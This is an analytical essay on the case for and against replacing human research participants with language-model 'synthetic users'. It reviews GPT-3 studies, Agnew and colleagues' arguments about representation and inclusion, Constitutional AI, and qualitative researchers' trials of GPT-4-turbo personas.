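# "Artificial inclusion": the case against replacing research participants with language models

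## Simulated participants and the 2023 GPT-3 experiment

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the academic study of how people use computers and how to design systems that suit them. It depends on participants, people who give information, judgements or feedback to a project without running it. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) describes their role in two settings. In HCI and the social sciences, participants take part in interviews, surveys, focus groups and experiments. In AI development, they supply and label training data, test a model's answers and, as members of the communities concerned, review the results.

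Since 2022, researchers and companies have proposed giving some of this work to large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue. They usually use a persona prompt, which tells the model what kind of person to answer as, such as a 45-year-old nurse or a first-time buyer with two children. A model that answers in such a role is a simulated participant, though companies tend to call it a "synthetic user".

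One company, Synthetic Users, took the phrase as its name. An early introduction to its product called "user research without users" a nascent discipline and offered product teams a quick, cheap way to check their assumptions. Customers get transcripts, themes and recommendations. The company's price list, *Research that pays for itself*, puts a simulated interview at $40 to $63, compared with $80 to $120 through a recruitment agency. The bigger saving is in time, since the company says a whole study takes under two minutes. *The Use of Large Language Models in HCI* (Salminen, Amin and colleagues, 2025) traces the demand to scarce resources, privacy concerns and the difficulty of proving that user research pays. Investors expect the demand to grow. In July 2026 the startup Simile raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion to sell surveys of AI "twins" of consumers (Dina, 2026, *Simile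 raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*).

### Interviewing GPT-3 about games

Simulated participants have stayed uncommon in academic HCI. Pang, Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI*, reviewed 153 papers on language models from the 2020 to 2024 meetings of CHI, the field's main conference, and found 11 that used a model as a participant or user. Hämäläinen, Tavast and Kunnari (2023) ran such a study in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic HCI Research Data*, which won a Best Paper award at CHI in April 2023. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer questions about video games experienced as art. GPT-3 is many generations out of date, so its scores don't show how a current model would perform.

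They chose the topic because it was hard. Earlier computer models of users could predict typing on a touchscreen or the difficulty of a game level, but not what a game had meant to somebody. Human answers were also available for comparison. Bopp, Vornhagen and Mekler had surveyed players about art experiences with games (*''My Soul Got a Little Bit Cleaner''*, 2021), and their open dataset holds 178 written descriptions (the published abstract counts 174 people). The data was released in July 2020, after the training data of the original GPT-3 models ended, so those models could not have copied the descriptions.

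The prompt was the opening of an interview transcript. A researcher welcomes a participant, who promises to answer as well as possible. The researcher asks whether the participant has ever experienced a digital game as art, and the prompt supplies the reply "Yes". The researcher then asks for a concrete description of one such experience in at least 50 words, as Bopp and colleagues had asked their respondents. The transcript ends there, and GPT-3 wrote the participant's answer. A script cut each generated answer at the first paragraph break and replaced any that ran to fewer than ten words or got stuck repeating itself, while the human answers were left unfiltered.

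This persona prompt includes very little detail, with no age, gender, country or gaming history. The 2022 poster *Neural Language Models as What If? -Engines for HCI Research* had found that GPT-3 could adapt its answers to demographic details, but the 2023 experiments left such details out. Each batch of simulated participants therefore came from running one prompt many times, and any differences between them came from randomness in how the model picks its next word.

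The first experiment tested whether people could tell GPT-3's answers from human ones. The researchers recruited judges on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and kept 155 after removing those who were careless or had weak English. Each judge read ten texts by people and ten by the GPT-3 version called davinci, knowing that half came from a machine. The judges called 923 of the 1,550 GPT-3 texts human (59.5%), and 844 of the 1,550 human texts (54.5%). The researchers summarized these results with d′ (d-prime), the rate at which a judge calls human texts human minus the rate at which the judge calls machine texts human, with both rates first converted to the scale of a normal distribution. A score of zero means that the judge cannot tell the two apart. The average was −0.15, meaning that judges tended to call machine texts human slightly more often than human texts.

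The researchers had predicted the opposite. The effect is small, though, and the judges' explanations suggest a cause. When asked what made an answer seem human, more than half of the judges mentioned emotion or feeling, and GPT-3's answers contained plenty of both. They were also longer, averaging 142 words against 81 for the human answers. The most convincing of the 100 texts, which 89% of its readers took for human, was GPT-3's account of coming home from high school to play *Journey*, a game about crossing a desert. A real player's breathless list of game worlds convinced only 25%. The judges had seen no practice examples, and few knew much about language technology, so the experiment measured how GPT-3's answers struck ordinary readers. Hämäläinen and colleagues treated passing such a test as necessary but not sufficient for useful data.

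In their second experiment, the three researchers looked for faults that a casual reader might miss. They sorted 200 GPT-3 answers into valid and invalid themselves. Half came from the prompt used in the first experiment, and half from a version that also included the words "I'm thinking of the game" as part of the participant's answer. On average, the researchers accepted 64% of the first batch and 79% of the second, but they disagreed a good deal. Their individual figures for the first batch were 54%, 62% and 76%. Most of the rejected answers rambled, didn't address the question or stopped before reaching a point, and software could probably catch many of those.

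The error in an answer about *Journey* was harder to catch. The narrator recalls travelling with a few other players, taking care of a baby, and becoming close to the child by the time it had grown up. The passage is coherent and rather touching, and only someone who knows the game would see that the experience could not have happened, because *Journey* has no baby. This kind of invention made up 7.6% of the faults the annotators found.

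### Believable answers, unrepresentative sets

The third experiment compared whole sets of answers, whereas the first two examined answers one at a time. Hämäläinen and colleagues generated 178 interviews with each of five GPT-3 versions, to match the 178 human answers, and added two follow-up questions asking what the game was called and what made the experience art. They included the earlier answers with each new question so that a simulated participant could stay consistent, and the answers were consistent by the researchers' measure of similarity.

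To compare the reasons, the researchers had GPT-3 reduce each human and GPT-3 explanation to short labels such as "emotional connection", grouped labels with similar meanings, and counted how often each group appeared. An advantage of using the same model to label both sets is that its biases affect both alike. The main themes matched well for davinci, the version closest to the human data overall. Aspects of the story were the most common theme in both sets, followed by music. Some of the rarer themes in the GPT-3 answers had no counterpart in the human answers.

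The games told a different story.

| | Human answers | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-mentioned game | *Zelda: Breath of the Wild* (10) | *Journey* (44) | *Journey* (151) |
| Mentions of *Journey* | 7 | 44 | 151 |
| Different games mentioned | 110 | 78 | 23 |

The newest version, text-davinci-002, named *Journey* in 151 of 178 interviews. The older davinci gave more varied answers but still mentioned only about 19 of the 110 games that people had named (17.3%).

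Simulated interviews can each be believable while the set misrepresents the population. A single text-davinci-002 interview about *Journey* may have nothing wrong with it, since seven real mentions of the game show that people do experience it as art. But a researcher who read all 178 interviews to learn which games players experience as art would find *Journey* in about 85% of them, compared with about 4% of the human data.

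Let p(x) be the share of people who would give answer x, and q(x) the share of simulated participants who give it. An answer is believable if p(x) is not negligible. A set of answers is representative if q(x) is close to p(x) for every answer that matters. A model that always gave the single most typical answer would produce believable answers but a very unrepresentative set. A larger sample would not fix this, because even ten thousand simulated participants would only give a more precise estimate of the 85%.

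Hämäläinen and colleagues used two measures that come close to this distinction. Precision is the portion of generated answers that lie near some real answer, and recall is the portion of real answers that the generated ones cover. Text-davinci-002 had higher precision than davinci but lower recall. The researchers attributed the lower recall to OpenAI's tuning of the newer version on human feedback, which improves the average answer but does nothing to encourage variety. Text-davinci-002 gave a narrower set of answers even though they ran it with randomness at full strength and turned davinci's down. OpenAI recommended text-davinci-002 as the default, but the researchers advised against using it to model users wherever diversity matters.

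The judges in the first experiment read davinci's answers, not text-davinci-002's, so the 59.5% and the 151 describe different models. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people mistook the answers that mentioned *Journey* so often for human ones, though davinci's answers have a milder form of the same problem, with 44 mentions against seven.

The human answers are also an imperfect benchmark. Bopp and colleagues did not have a representative sample of players, and most of the 110 games came up only once or twice, so a second group of 178 people would have missed many of them too. The paper does not compare two groups of people, which makes the 17.3% hard to interpret. Part of the gap arises because davinci's training data ended before *The Last of Us Part II*, which six people named, came out in June 2020. The *Journey* figure is much stronger evidence of a difference from human answers,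 because it is hard to imagine a second group of players in which 85% name the same game.

The kind of likeness a buyer needs depends on the question. If market research is essentially a prediction problem, as the economist John Horton argues in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI as a tool for market research*, a firm needs simulated participants to hold each view in the same proportions as real people. Synthetic Users advertises a match of 85% to 92% between its simulated interviews and real ones. It describes its scoring method in *How we compare interviews to ensure we improve our Synthetic Organic Parity*: shared themes count for 30% of the score, depth and specificity for 30%, coverage for 20% and "qualitative alignment" for 20%. The firm's worked example compares eight interviews with British schoolteachers to eight simulated ones, and it concedes that the scoring involves subjective judgement.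 The formula doesn't measure how many people hold a given view. Davinci's answers also shared their main themes with the human ones, but they named *Journey* six times as often.

### Fake answers and pilot studies

Based on their results, Hämäläinen and colleagues warned that if GPT-3 could write answers that strangers took for human, people paid to fill in online surveys could have a model do the work, and researchers might no longer be able to trust such data. No one had yet been able to test this warning. In an Aalto University news item, Hämäläinen said more bluntly that no self-reported data from the internet could be trusted any more and that it might be time to abandon platforms like Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

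That looks about right for Mechanical Turk. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each. They suspected AI-written answers from 83.7% of participants on Mechanical Turk and 8% on Prolific. Their evidence was mostly patterns of copying and pasting, along with participants' own admissions, so it isn't proof. A preprint covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* tested only for surveys that a bot had completed outright. It flagged about 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and fewer than 1% from twelve other suppliers. Prolific paid for that study and built the detector.

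The forecast has so far been too pessimistic for Prolific. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users to their Prolific records. About 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but the researchers found its use in only 1% of 712,930 submissions and detected no rise over more than three years. The count leaves out other chatbots, which most of the 408 also used, but it is still far from showing a collapse.

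When people paste in a model's answers, those answers can be narrow, like the ones in the *Journey* set. Xu and Malkin asked their participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people they suspected of using AI, 16 chose a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other participants chose a scientist.

The 2023 paper recommended that honest researchers use simulated answers at the start of a project. The answers arrive in the same format as real data, so a team can use them to find bugs in its analysis software before it pays any participants. Reading them may also suggest questions to ask. The researchers expected GPT-3 to do better on moods and motives, which affect much of the text a model learns from, than on facts about particular products, which affect little of it. Their results fit that expectation, since the themes in the simulated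 answers were close to those in real ones but the games were badly off. They warned that a researcher who practises on a model may carry its bias into interviews with real people, but added that web searches and small trial interviews can mislead in the same way. They did not test whether practising on a model improves an interview.

Hämäläinen and colleagues wrote that any finding needs to be confirmed with real data. They also said explicitly that simulated answers could never replace those of human participants, and Hämäläinen repeated to Aalto University that models "cannot and should not" do so. Agnew and colleagues nevertheless listed the paper among sixteen "substitution proposals", their term for papers and products that test or offer language models in roles that participants normally fill.

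## Agnew and colleagues on representation and power

Agnew and colleagues wanted to know why people would replace research participants with language models. They began with eight sources that had attracted attention in the journals and conferences they followed or on social media. They then searched the works these sources cited and the works that cited them, leaving out any that discussed the idea without testing or pursuing it. This produced sixteen sources: thirteen papers and technical reports, and the websites of three companies (Synthetic Users, OpinioAI and User Persona). They judged that ten favoured substitution, five were mixed and one was critical.

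The most common motive was speed, which came up in fourteen of the sixteen proposals. Synthetic Users, for example, told its customers to "simulate to accelerate". Eight mentioned lower cost, including a paper by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues, who put the cost of a model's labels at about a thirtieth of what Mechanical Turk workers charge. Eight cited more diverse data as a possible benefit. Gati Aher and colleagues, for instance, saw a simple way to simulate differences of gender and race. Six mentioned protecting people from harm. Aher's team gave the example of testing what to say to a suicidal person, which nobody could ethically do in an experiment on people.

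Agnew and colleagues have some sympathy for these motives. Funding in HCI is so tight that many researchers depend on industry partners, and cheap simulated answers would most help researchers outside the big corporate laboratories.

The counts describe a few prominent proposals and can't show how common each motive is. The team chose proposals partly for their visibility, and some of that visibility came from opponents. Both of the social media posts that the team cites as examples are critical. The label "substitution proposal" also fits some of the sixteen only loosely. It covers Hämäläinen and colleagues, despite their disclaimer, and the one paper that the team coded as critical. These problems don't affect the argument that follows, which doesn't depend on the counts. More recently, *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes such substitution as increasingly popular and cites one project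 that replaced both the scientist and the subjects with language models.

### What better models could fix

Agnew and colleagues list four practical obstacles. Models invent facts and give no sign of doing so. They learn attitudes from the text of one period, so a model trained before 2018 would not reflect the change in privacy worries among social media users after March of that year. They reproduce the opinions of liberal, well-educated and well-paid people more readily than those of people who are old, religious or widowed. And they mostly produce text, whereas psychologists also measure reaction times, facial expressions and pupil size.

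The team grants that engineers may overcome all four obstacles, and points out that AI research has often beaten experts' forecasts. It also grants that one motive for replacing participants, protecting them from harm, survives the obstacles, because even a poor simulation keeps people out of a risky study. That may concede too much, since a study that harms no participants might still harm patients later. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?* raises the possibility that a model's answers about suicide would differ from those of people at risk and so mislead whoever designs their treatment. Matt Hodgkinson, a council member of the Committee on Publication Ethics, called this "so incredibly risky".

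The conflicts of value are different. They concern who takes part in a project and what power those people have, and a more accurate answer changes neither. Two of the values, representation and inclusion, come from political thought. (The third, understanding, is about what researchers can learn from people whose place they could imagine taking.)

### The argument

Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, defined participation as citizen power. The essay was about American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes, where officials often invited poor residents to endorse plans they had no part in making. Arnstein considered participation an empty ritual if it left power where it was.

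Agnew and colleagues draw two goals from this. Representation means making people's interests and views present in a process and responding to them. The wording follows the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, for whom to represent is to "make present again", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* puts it. Inclusion means giving participants agency and power over the process. Set out step by step, the argument runs roughly as follows:

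1. A project that relies on participants should represent them and include them.
2. Representing people means responding to them, so they need some way to correct the project when it gets them wrong or when they change their minds.
3. People whom a model simulates have no such way to correct it.
4. Including people means giving them some power over the project.
5. Human participants have some power, because they can withhold data, opt out, object or report wrongdoing. When a model takes their place, those powers pass to the developer or disappear.
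6. Replacing participants with a model therefore fails to represent or include them, however accurate the model is.

The demand for a response in step 2 separates representation from accuracy. Political theorists distinguish delegates, who follow their constituents' preferences, from trustees, who follow their own judgement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. According to *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), researchers usually grade AI representatives as delegates, by how closely their answers match what people say they want. But suppose a model predicts the views of a housing estate's tenants perfectly today. If the tenants turn against a plan next month, they have no way to make the model reflect that. They would have much the same problem with a delegate who had always voted as they wanted but stopped taking their calls. The developer could keep surveying the tenants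 and updating the model, but then the tenants would be participants again.

A person who sees something unethical in a study can report it to a regulator or a newspaper, but Agnew and colleagues say that a language model will not. Even if a future model did, its developer could train it to stop.

### Diversity without the people

The conflict is greatest when researchers simulate marginalized groups to make their data more diverse. Courtni Byun and colleagues suggested simulating "vulnerable populations", and the three companies offer to vary traits such as ethnicity, income and political views.

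"Diversity" can mean a wider range of answers in a dataset or a wider range of people with a say in research. Researchers came to care about diversity partly because scientists had long abused some groups and ignored others. A simulation can at best widen the range of answers. Researchers who used to leave a group out would still be leaving it out, but their data would no longer show the omission, and they would have less reason to recruit anyone from that group. Agnew and colleagues add that this repeats an old habit of treating the work of such groups as worth little and easy to replace. Models also tend to get these groups in particular wrong, and their members would have no way to correct the errors.

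Defenders of simulation can reply that the realistic alternative is often to consult nobody. A small team with no budget won't recruit twenty blind users, and a simulated one might catch a fault before the product ships. That seems a fair reason to run the simulation, but not to tell anyone that blind people had a say in the design. Recruiting real people has problems too. Dalal, Hall and Johnson argue in *Provocation* that the usual ways of involving communities in AI development are not explicit enough about what marginalized people stand to gain or lose by taking part.

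### How much power is there to lose?

Most people who answer a survey or label data have very little say. They don't choose the questions, and many never see the results. If they already have so little influence, it is hard to see what they would lose if a model replaced them.

Arnstein's own scheme makes the difficulty worse. The ladder in the essay's title has eight rungs. Manipulation and therapy, at the bottom, don't count as participation. Informing, consultation and placation are forms of tokenism, and only partnership, delegated power and citizen control give people real power. Attitude surveys belong to consultation, the fourth rung, which Arnstein calls a sham unless something stronger accompanies it. "Nothing ever happens with those damned questions," one woman complained, except that the surveyor earned $3 an hour and her washing didn't get done. She would have lost nothing if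 a model had replaced that survey, and she would have saved some time.

Study after study had found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Arnstein thought they asked for playgrounds because they didn't know free health insurance was possible. A perfect simulation of those mothers wouldn't have improved the survey, because it would have produced the same answer to the same questions.

Agnew and colleagues answer the difficulty by distinguishing shallow from authentic participation. In shallow participation, people are merely present, which makes the project look respectable. In authentic participation, they help set the agenda, influence the work as it goes on, and have ways to resist it or seek redress. Agnew and colleagues object that replacing participants with language models abandons authentic participation.

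If authentic participation is the standard, most surveys and labelling jobs already fail it, so this reply counts against them about as much as it counts against models. To explain what is wrong with replacing one inauthentic exercise with a cheaper one, Agnew and colleagues must instead rely on the smaller powers in step 5, which even a badly treated participant has.

Those powers can matter. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed lessons in shopping because local shops overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shops gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. This was only consultation, but it let the residents reject the idea behind the plan. A well-read model might also have mentioned the credit, but the planners could have ignored it without consequence. People who feel ignored can make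 trouble, as in New Haven, where residents demanded control of their programme after repeated staged meetings.

People also have power because a project needs them. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) cites the Reddit moderators who closed more than 8,000 forums, which it describes as a protest against the company's data dealings with AI firms. A boycott like that works only if the company can't easily get the material elsewhere. Once a passable simulation exists, even the people who still take part have less to bargain with. Agnew and colleagues don't make this argument explicitly, but it may be the best reason to worry about substitution even where participation is limited.

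How much this matters depends on why participation is valuable. Suppose a model predicted every resident's wishes and officials always acted on them. If participation is good only because it leads to better decisions, the residents have lost nothing. If it is good because it gives them power, they have lost a protection they would need if the officials stopped listening. If it is good in itself, the officials have already wronged them, much as a government would wrong voters by cancelling an election because the forecast was certain.

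Agnew and colleagues base their argument mostly on power. They come closest to treating participation as good in itself when they say that people may be happy to give up the role of participant, but that somebody should ask them first. The comparison with an election is persuasive because a government's decisions bind its citizens, but it is much less persuasive for shoppers comparing two crisp packets, who have no obvious claim to a say in the design.

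### Does Constitutional AI simulate anyone?

Four of the sixteen sources concern AI development, where the people in question are annotators paid to label or rate data. In three, researchers had models do this work. The fourth, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), is harder to classify.

AI companies commonly train assistants on human feedback. Paid workers compare pairs of answers, and the company uses their choices to train a second model, the preference model, to score the assistant's answers during further training. Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness but had a model make the 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness. For each pair, the model received one of sixteen written principles, drawn at random, and chose the answer that fit it better.

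Most of the principles just name qualities, such as being less harmful or more polite. Two mention imagined people. Under one, the model chooses the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give, and under the other, it considers what someone like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say. These people are examples of how the assistant should talk. The model was not asked to imitate the crowdworkers who used to compare the answers, for instance by answering as a 30-year-old from Ohio would. A principle that Anthropic later gave its assistant Claude comes closer to simulation. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic gave 'Claude' a set of written moral values*, Claude was to choose the response least likely to offend any non-western cultural tradition, which a model can do only by guessing how members of a group would react.

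The objection from representation therefore mostly doesn't apply to Constitutional AI, which seldom claims to show what any particular people think. The objection from inclusion still applies, because the people who write the principles take over whatever influence the annotators had. Bai and colleagues admitted that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way and said a larger set of stakeholders should redo them.

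The annotators had little influence to begin with. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can understand the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels, which companies often keep private. Outsiders can at least read a short list of principles and argue with it. Anthropic's April 2023 policy memo, *Constitutional AI*, adds that the method spares workers from reading offensive output and that the public could help draft the principles.

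Anthropic then tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI*, for which about 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic trained one small model on principles drawn from the results and another on its own list. The two lists shared roughly half their ideas, but the public's emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. People who tried the models rated them equally helpful and harmless, and the model trained on the public's principles was less biased on a test covering nine social categories.

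A model still made the comparisons, but the voters probably had more influence over the rules than an annotator gets by choosing between two answers. Removing people from one job can therefore coincide with giving them more power in another, which the argument from inclusion doesn't account for. The voters' power was still limited, because the organizers decided whom to invite, screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, removed statements they judged unsuitable, and merged and reworded others. Arnstein would probably have called this placation, in which citizens advise and the powerful keep the right to decide. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document explaining the values it wants Claude to have. It sought comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, and did not mention a public vote in its announcement.

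### Substitutes under supervision

Agnew and colleagues call the conflicts with representation, inclusion and understanding intrinsic, both to the models and to replacement, and say that better performance alone cannot relieve them. Their conclusion is in tension with this, because it sketches a form of substitution that might be acceptable. Participants would help set the agenda at the outset, then monitor whether their substitutes were conveying their views, complain when they weren't, and have some means of redress.

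The word "alone" allows for this. If the problem is that people can't correct or control a simulation of themselves, giving them control should remove much of it. *AI Automatons* (2025) similarly suggests that some worries may ease when a person has full control over what a simulation of them includes and when others can use it. But then the problem comes from how companies and researchers use the models, and calling it intrinsic to the models is misleading. People who set the agenda and supervise the work are participants in the ordinary sense, so the proposal isn't really replacement. It would also use up some of the time and money that substitution was meant to save.

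People might not do the supervising, however. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe a public website where an AI agent interviews each user and then joins debates on that user's behalf. Users can edit or withdraw whatever the agent writes, and a weekly email shows them one recent action that seems likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with their opinions, but some of the opinions seemed to need checking. In one debate, agents wrote 54 opinions without consulting their users, and 36 of these opened with the same phrase.

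Another problem is that even with closer involvement, people can approve of a model that doesn't always answer as they would. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, had 12 people in Britain correct a written description of themselves, which a model then used to answer questions about household energy. The participants tested and refined their agents, and ten of the 12 strongly agreed that the result represented them well. On a new set of questions, the match between the agents' answers and the participants' was mixed. The agents never chose the neutral option, though people sometimes did. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power is scarce, the agent was in favour and the person against.

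A sample of twelve people is too small to show how large the gap is, and people's answers on an unfamiliar topic can change from one day to the next. The one-sidedness is more worrying, because no participant could have noticed it. Each saw only one agent, usually after correcting its mistakes, and the tilt towards slower charging shows up only when someone compares all the agents with all the people. For supervision to work as Agnew and colleagues intend, participants would need to see that comparison and be able to withdraw their agents because of it.

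## Consent, lived experience and what an interview can teach

Even if participants closely supervised their substitutes, Agnew and colleagues would doubt how much researchers could learn from the results. Understanding is the third value they think substitution undermines.

### Trading places

Suppose a researcher shows someone two designs for a website and asks which they prefer, on a scale from one to seven. The person clicks "two", and the researcher infers from the click alone that they prefer the first design. Agnew and colleagues point out that this inference assumes the researcher, in the same position, would have clicked "two" for much the same reason. This assumption is called intersubjectivity, or "the possibility of trading places". It can be weak even between people, since a researcher in an unfamiliar culture has to learn a good deal about local life before inferring much from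 anyone's clicks.

Now suppose an alien appears in the laboratory and knocks the mouse, and the computer records a "two". The data look the same, but the researcher has no good reason to count this as a vote for the first design, because the alien may not have preferences.

Agnew and colleagues concede that language models are less foreign than this, since they learn from human text. When a model picks from a list of products, it tends to pick the first, and a researcher might reasonably suspect that shoppers do the same. But they think a person can trade places with a model only to a very limited extent. They also worry that researchers will forget this, because fluent language tempts people to treat a model as a person.

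The alien is less of a problem for a researcher who only wants predictions. If its clicks each evening always matched those of the next day's human visitors, the researcher could use them as a forecast without knowing anything about what the alien wanted. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, calls this kind of defence reliabilism, the view that people can justify using a model nobody understands if its results have proved dependable. Sceptics answer that a faulty process can produce correct results. Flórez Sánchez also warns against assuming that success in one area of psychology will carry over to another.

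A reliabilist therefore needs human answers to check the model against for each kind of question. This check is feasible for website ratings but much harder for open-ended interviews, which researchers often hold to learn things nobody had thought to ask about.

### Nineteen researchers and their own interviews

For *Simulacrum of Stories* (2024), Kapania, Agnew and colleagues asked 19 qualitative researchers to try such interviews. Qualitative researchers study people's experiences through methods such as long interviews and observation. All 19 worked in the United States, 16 of them in universities. Each brought a transcript from one of their own projects and spent 30 to 45 minutes putting similar questions to OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo. They used a template to specify whom the model should answer as and to request lived experiences and anecdotes. In total, the researchers wrote 44 persona prompts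 and collected 179 answers, which averaged about 357 words.

Their first impressions were quite good. Henri (the names are pseudonyms) had interviewed older adults, and in the model's answers he recognized their complaints about having no say over daily routines in care homes. Nadia also found that the answers fit her results, but she wondered whether recruiting through social media had missed the same people who are missing from a model's training data.

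They grew more critical as the conversations went on. Cameron, who studied how people see decisions made by algorithms, first had the model answer as a low-income 18-year-old Latina from Southeast Texas who would be the first in her family to attend college and had just won a place at an Ivy League university. Cameron's second prompt described only a college applicant with an Ivy League place. The model described that applicant as having prepared early, with ample resources, many activities outside class and a supportive family, and as struggling mainly to balance schoolwork with deadlines. The answers for the Latina student focused on what her community lacked, and Cameron thought they overlooked its strengths.

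The two could differ without either being wrong, since a student from a poor family probably would have had fewer resources. Cameron was bothered by what the model filled in when it was given no background. It made the applicant privileged and assumed that admission rewards merit, an assumption many of her human participants disputed. A short persona prompt like the one in the GPT-3 experiment is therefore not neutral. Long prompts have a different problem, because when Nolan wrote a detailed description of a participant, the model mostly repeated it back.

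Kapania and colleagues sorted the researchers' criticisms into six limitations:

1. The answers lacked "palpability", the particular people, places and events that make an account feel lived. The model mentioned an unsafe neighbourhood without explaining what made it unsafe. Real drivers told stories about things like a car breaking down on a Saturday evening.
2. The researcher had too much influence. Sophia pointed out that nobody who recruits real people can order only Ghanaian immigrants in their mid-thirties. A researcher can also rerun a prompt until the answer fits.
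3. Nobody could tell whose view the model was giving. Elliot, who studied workers' opinions of AI, got a worker who praised the technology for benefits that managers believe in.
4. Stereotypes crowded out the views of communities. Laila studied Black creators on YouTube, and the model chose stereotypically Black-sounding names when the topic involved Black history.
5. Participants lost their consent and agency, including the chance to disagree. Daria had assumed that ride-hailing apps tell drivers very little, until some drivers said they got all the information they needed. The model rarely challenged a question in this way.
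6. The practice could discredit qualitative research by suggesting that software does the same work faster. It could also cost researchers the trust of communities that earlier researchers exploited.

A better model or prompt could fix part of this, for instance by producing more anecdotes or arguing with the interviewer. Some of the 19 got anecdotes from GPT-4-turbo but doubted that these were valid data. Their doubt was justified because a driver's story about a breakdown is useful evidence only if the car broke down. A model that gave more vivid answers would only generate a more convincing account of a fabricated breakdown, much as GPT-3 generated the fictional baby in *Journey*.

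The study is weak evidence about what current models can do. It used one model, now well out of date, with no extra training for the task. The researchers had little coaching in writing persona prompts, knew which answers came from the model, and had professional reasons to hope it would do badly. William Agnew is an author of both this study and the earlier review, so the two are not independent. Qualitative researchers can also be more open to models as tools than as participants. Le Quéré and co-authors (2025) interviewed twenty such researchers about using models as tools, and many thought it promising.

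Kapania and colleagues published the study at CHI in 2025. One of them, Hoda Heidari, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Can Generative AI Replace Humans in Qualitative Research Studies?* that models cannot supply the nuances human participants do, "no matter how good the technology is". Nineteen sessions with one model can't establish that. The claim needs an argument that applies to any model, and Kapania and colleagues offer arguments about consent and knowledge.

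### Two kinds of missing consent

A human participant can decline to answer. Sophia once asked a gig worker about a practice called "renter-ship" and could tell that he knew more than he was comfortable saying. A model playing that worker might have answered the question.

It is not obvious whom this would wrong. The simulated worker is not a particular person, so the model has not overridden anyone's refusal, and novelists and journalists often describe groups without asking every member. The complaint is stronger if the researcher presents the answer as what gig workers say, because actual gig workers might have chosen to keep quiet. A ready answer would also have hidden from Sophia that the subject was sensitive, which she learned from the man's reluctance.

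The other consent problem is that data subjects, the people whose writing trained the model, never agreed to let their words be used as interview data. Kapania and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI have signed contracts for access to Reddit posts, and that OpenAI regards training on public internet material as fair use. Research ethics can require more than copyright law does. When Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed Twitter users, many said that researchers should not be able to use tweets without explicit consent.

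But this objection seems to apply to any use of a language model, not only to simulating research participants. If the wrong lies in training a model on people's writing without asking them, the company committed it before any researcher used the model. Someone who uses the model to correct spelling benefits from that wrong as much as someone who uses it to simulate a gig worker.

There are still some reasons to single out simulated interviews. Unlike a spelling correction, a simulated interview is supposed to convey the experience of the people whose text the model learned from, and researchers normally ask permission for that. It may also expose people, such as the workers in Kapania and colleagues' example who discuss on Reddit how to resist their employers. Their tactics might have stayed largely unknown if a model had not repeated them to a researcher. Lin (2025), in *Large Language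 Models as Psychological Simulators*, generally favours careful simulation but shares the concern that it uses people's words far outside their original context.

However, a researcher who reads the same forum and quotes from it exposes its members more directly than a model that blends thousands of posts. The objection from data subjects is therefore mostly an objection to how companies build language models. It is a stronger objection to simulated interviews when a small group has something it wants to keep private, but it adds very little when researchers want to know which of two web pages looks better.

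The two consent problems also need different remedies. Even if a company trained a model only on text whose writers had agreed, a researcher could still use it to depict gig workers without asking them. Researchers have since built agents from interviews with consenting people, which comes closer to solving both problems but still requires recruiting and interviewing those people first.

Kapania and colleagues link consent to a broader criticism, the "surrogate effect", from Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora's book *Surrogate Humanity*. Atanasoski and Vora argue that technologies such as robots and AI are promoted as freeing people from degrading work, while the people whose labour keeps the machines running are hidden. A simulated study depends on everyone who wrote the training text and on the often underpaid workers who labelled data and corrected the model's errors, even though it appears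 to have no participants. These people get little or nothing from a simulated interview, whereas each of the 19 researchers who took part in Kapania and colleagues' study got a $45 gift card. This criticism, too, applies to any use of a language model, but simulated participants add a further loss because the model takes the place of the communities whose words it learned from.

### Knowledge from somewhere

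The argument about knowledge comes from Haraway's *Situated Knowledges* (1988), a feminist essay on scientific objectivity. Haraway held that everyone sees from a particular position, and that people become more objective by acknowledging theirs, because others can then hold them to account. Haraway called the claim to see everything from nowhere a "god trick". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* gives an example of situated knowledge: a thief sees a lock as a frustrating obstacle, while its owner finds it comforting.

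Kapania and colleagues argue that a model's answers can't be located in this way. Sophia wanted to know whether GPT-4-turbo had learned about driving for Uber from Uberpeople.net, a forum for drivers, or from the testimonials on Uber's website, but she had no way to find out.

Haraway's essay does, however, allow that embodiment need not be organic, and it treats a spy satellite's camera as another specific way of seeing. Haraway objected to knowledge that nobody can trace or answer for. By that standard, a model trained only on posts from one drivers' forum between known dates would be a real improvement.

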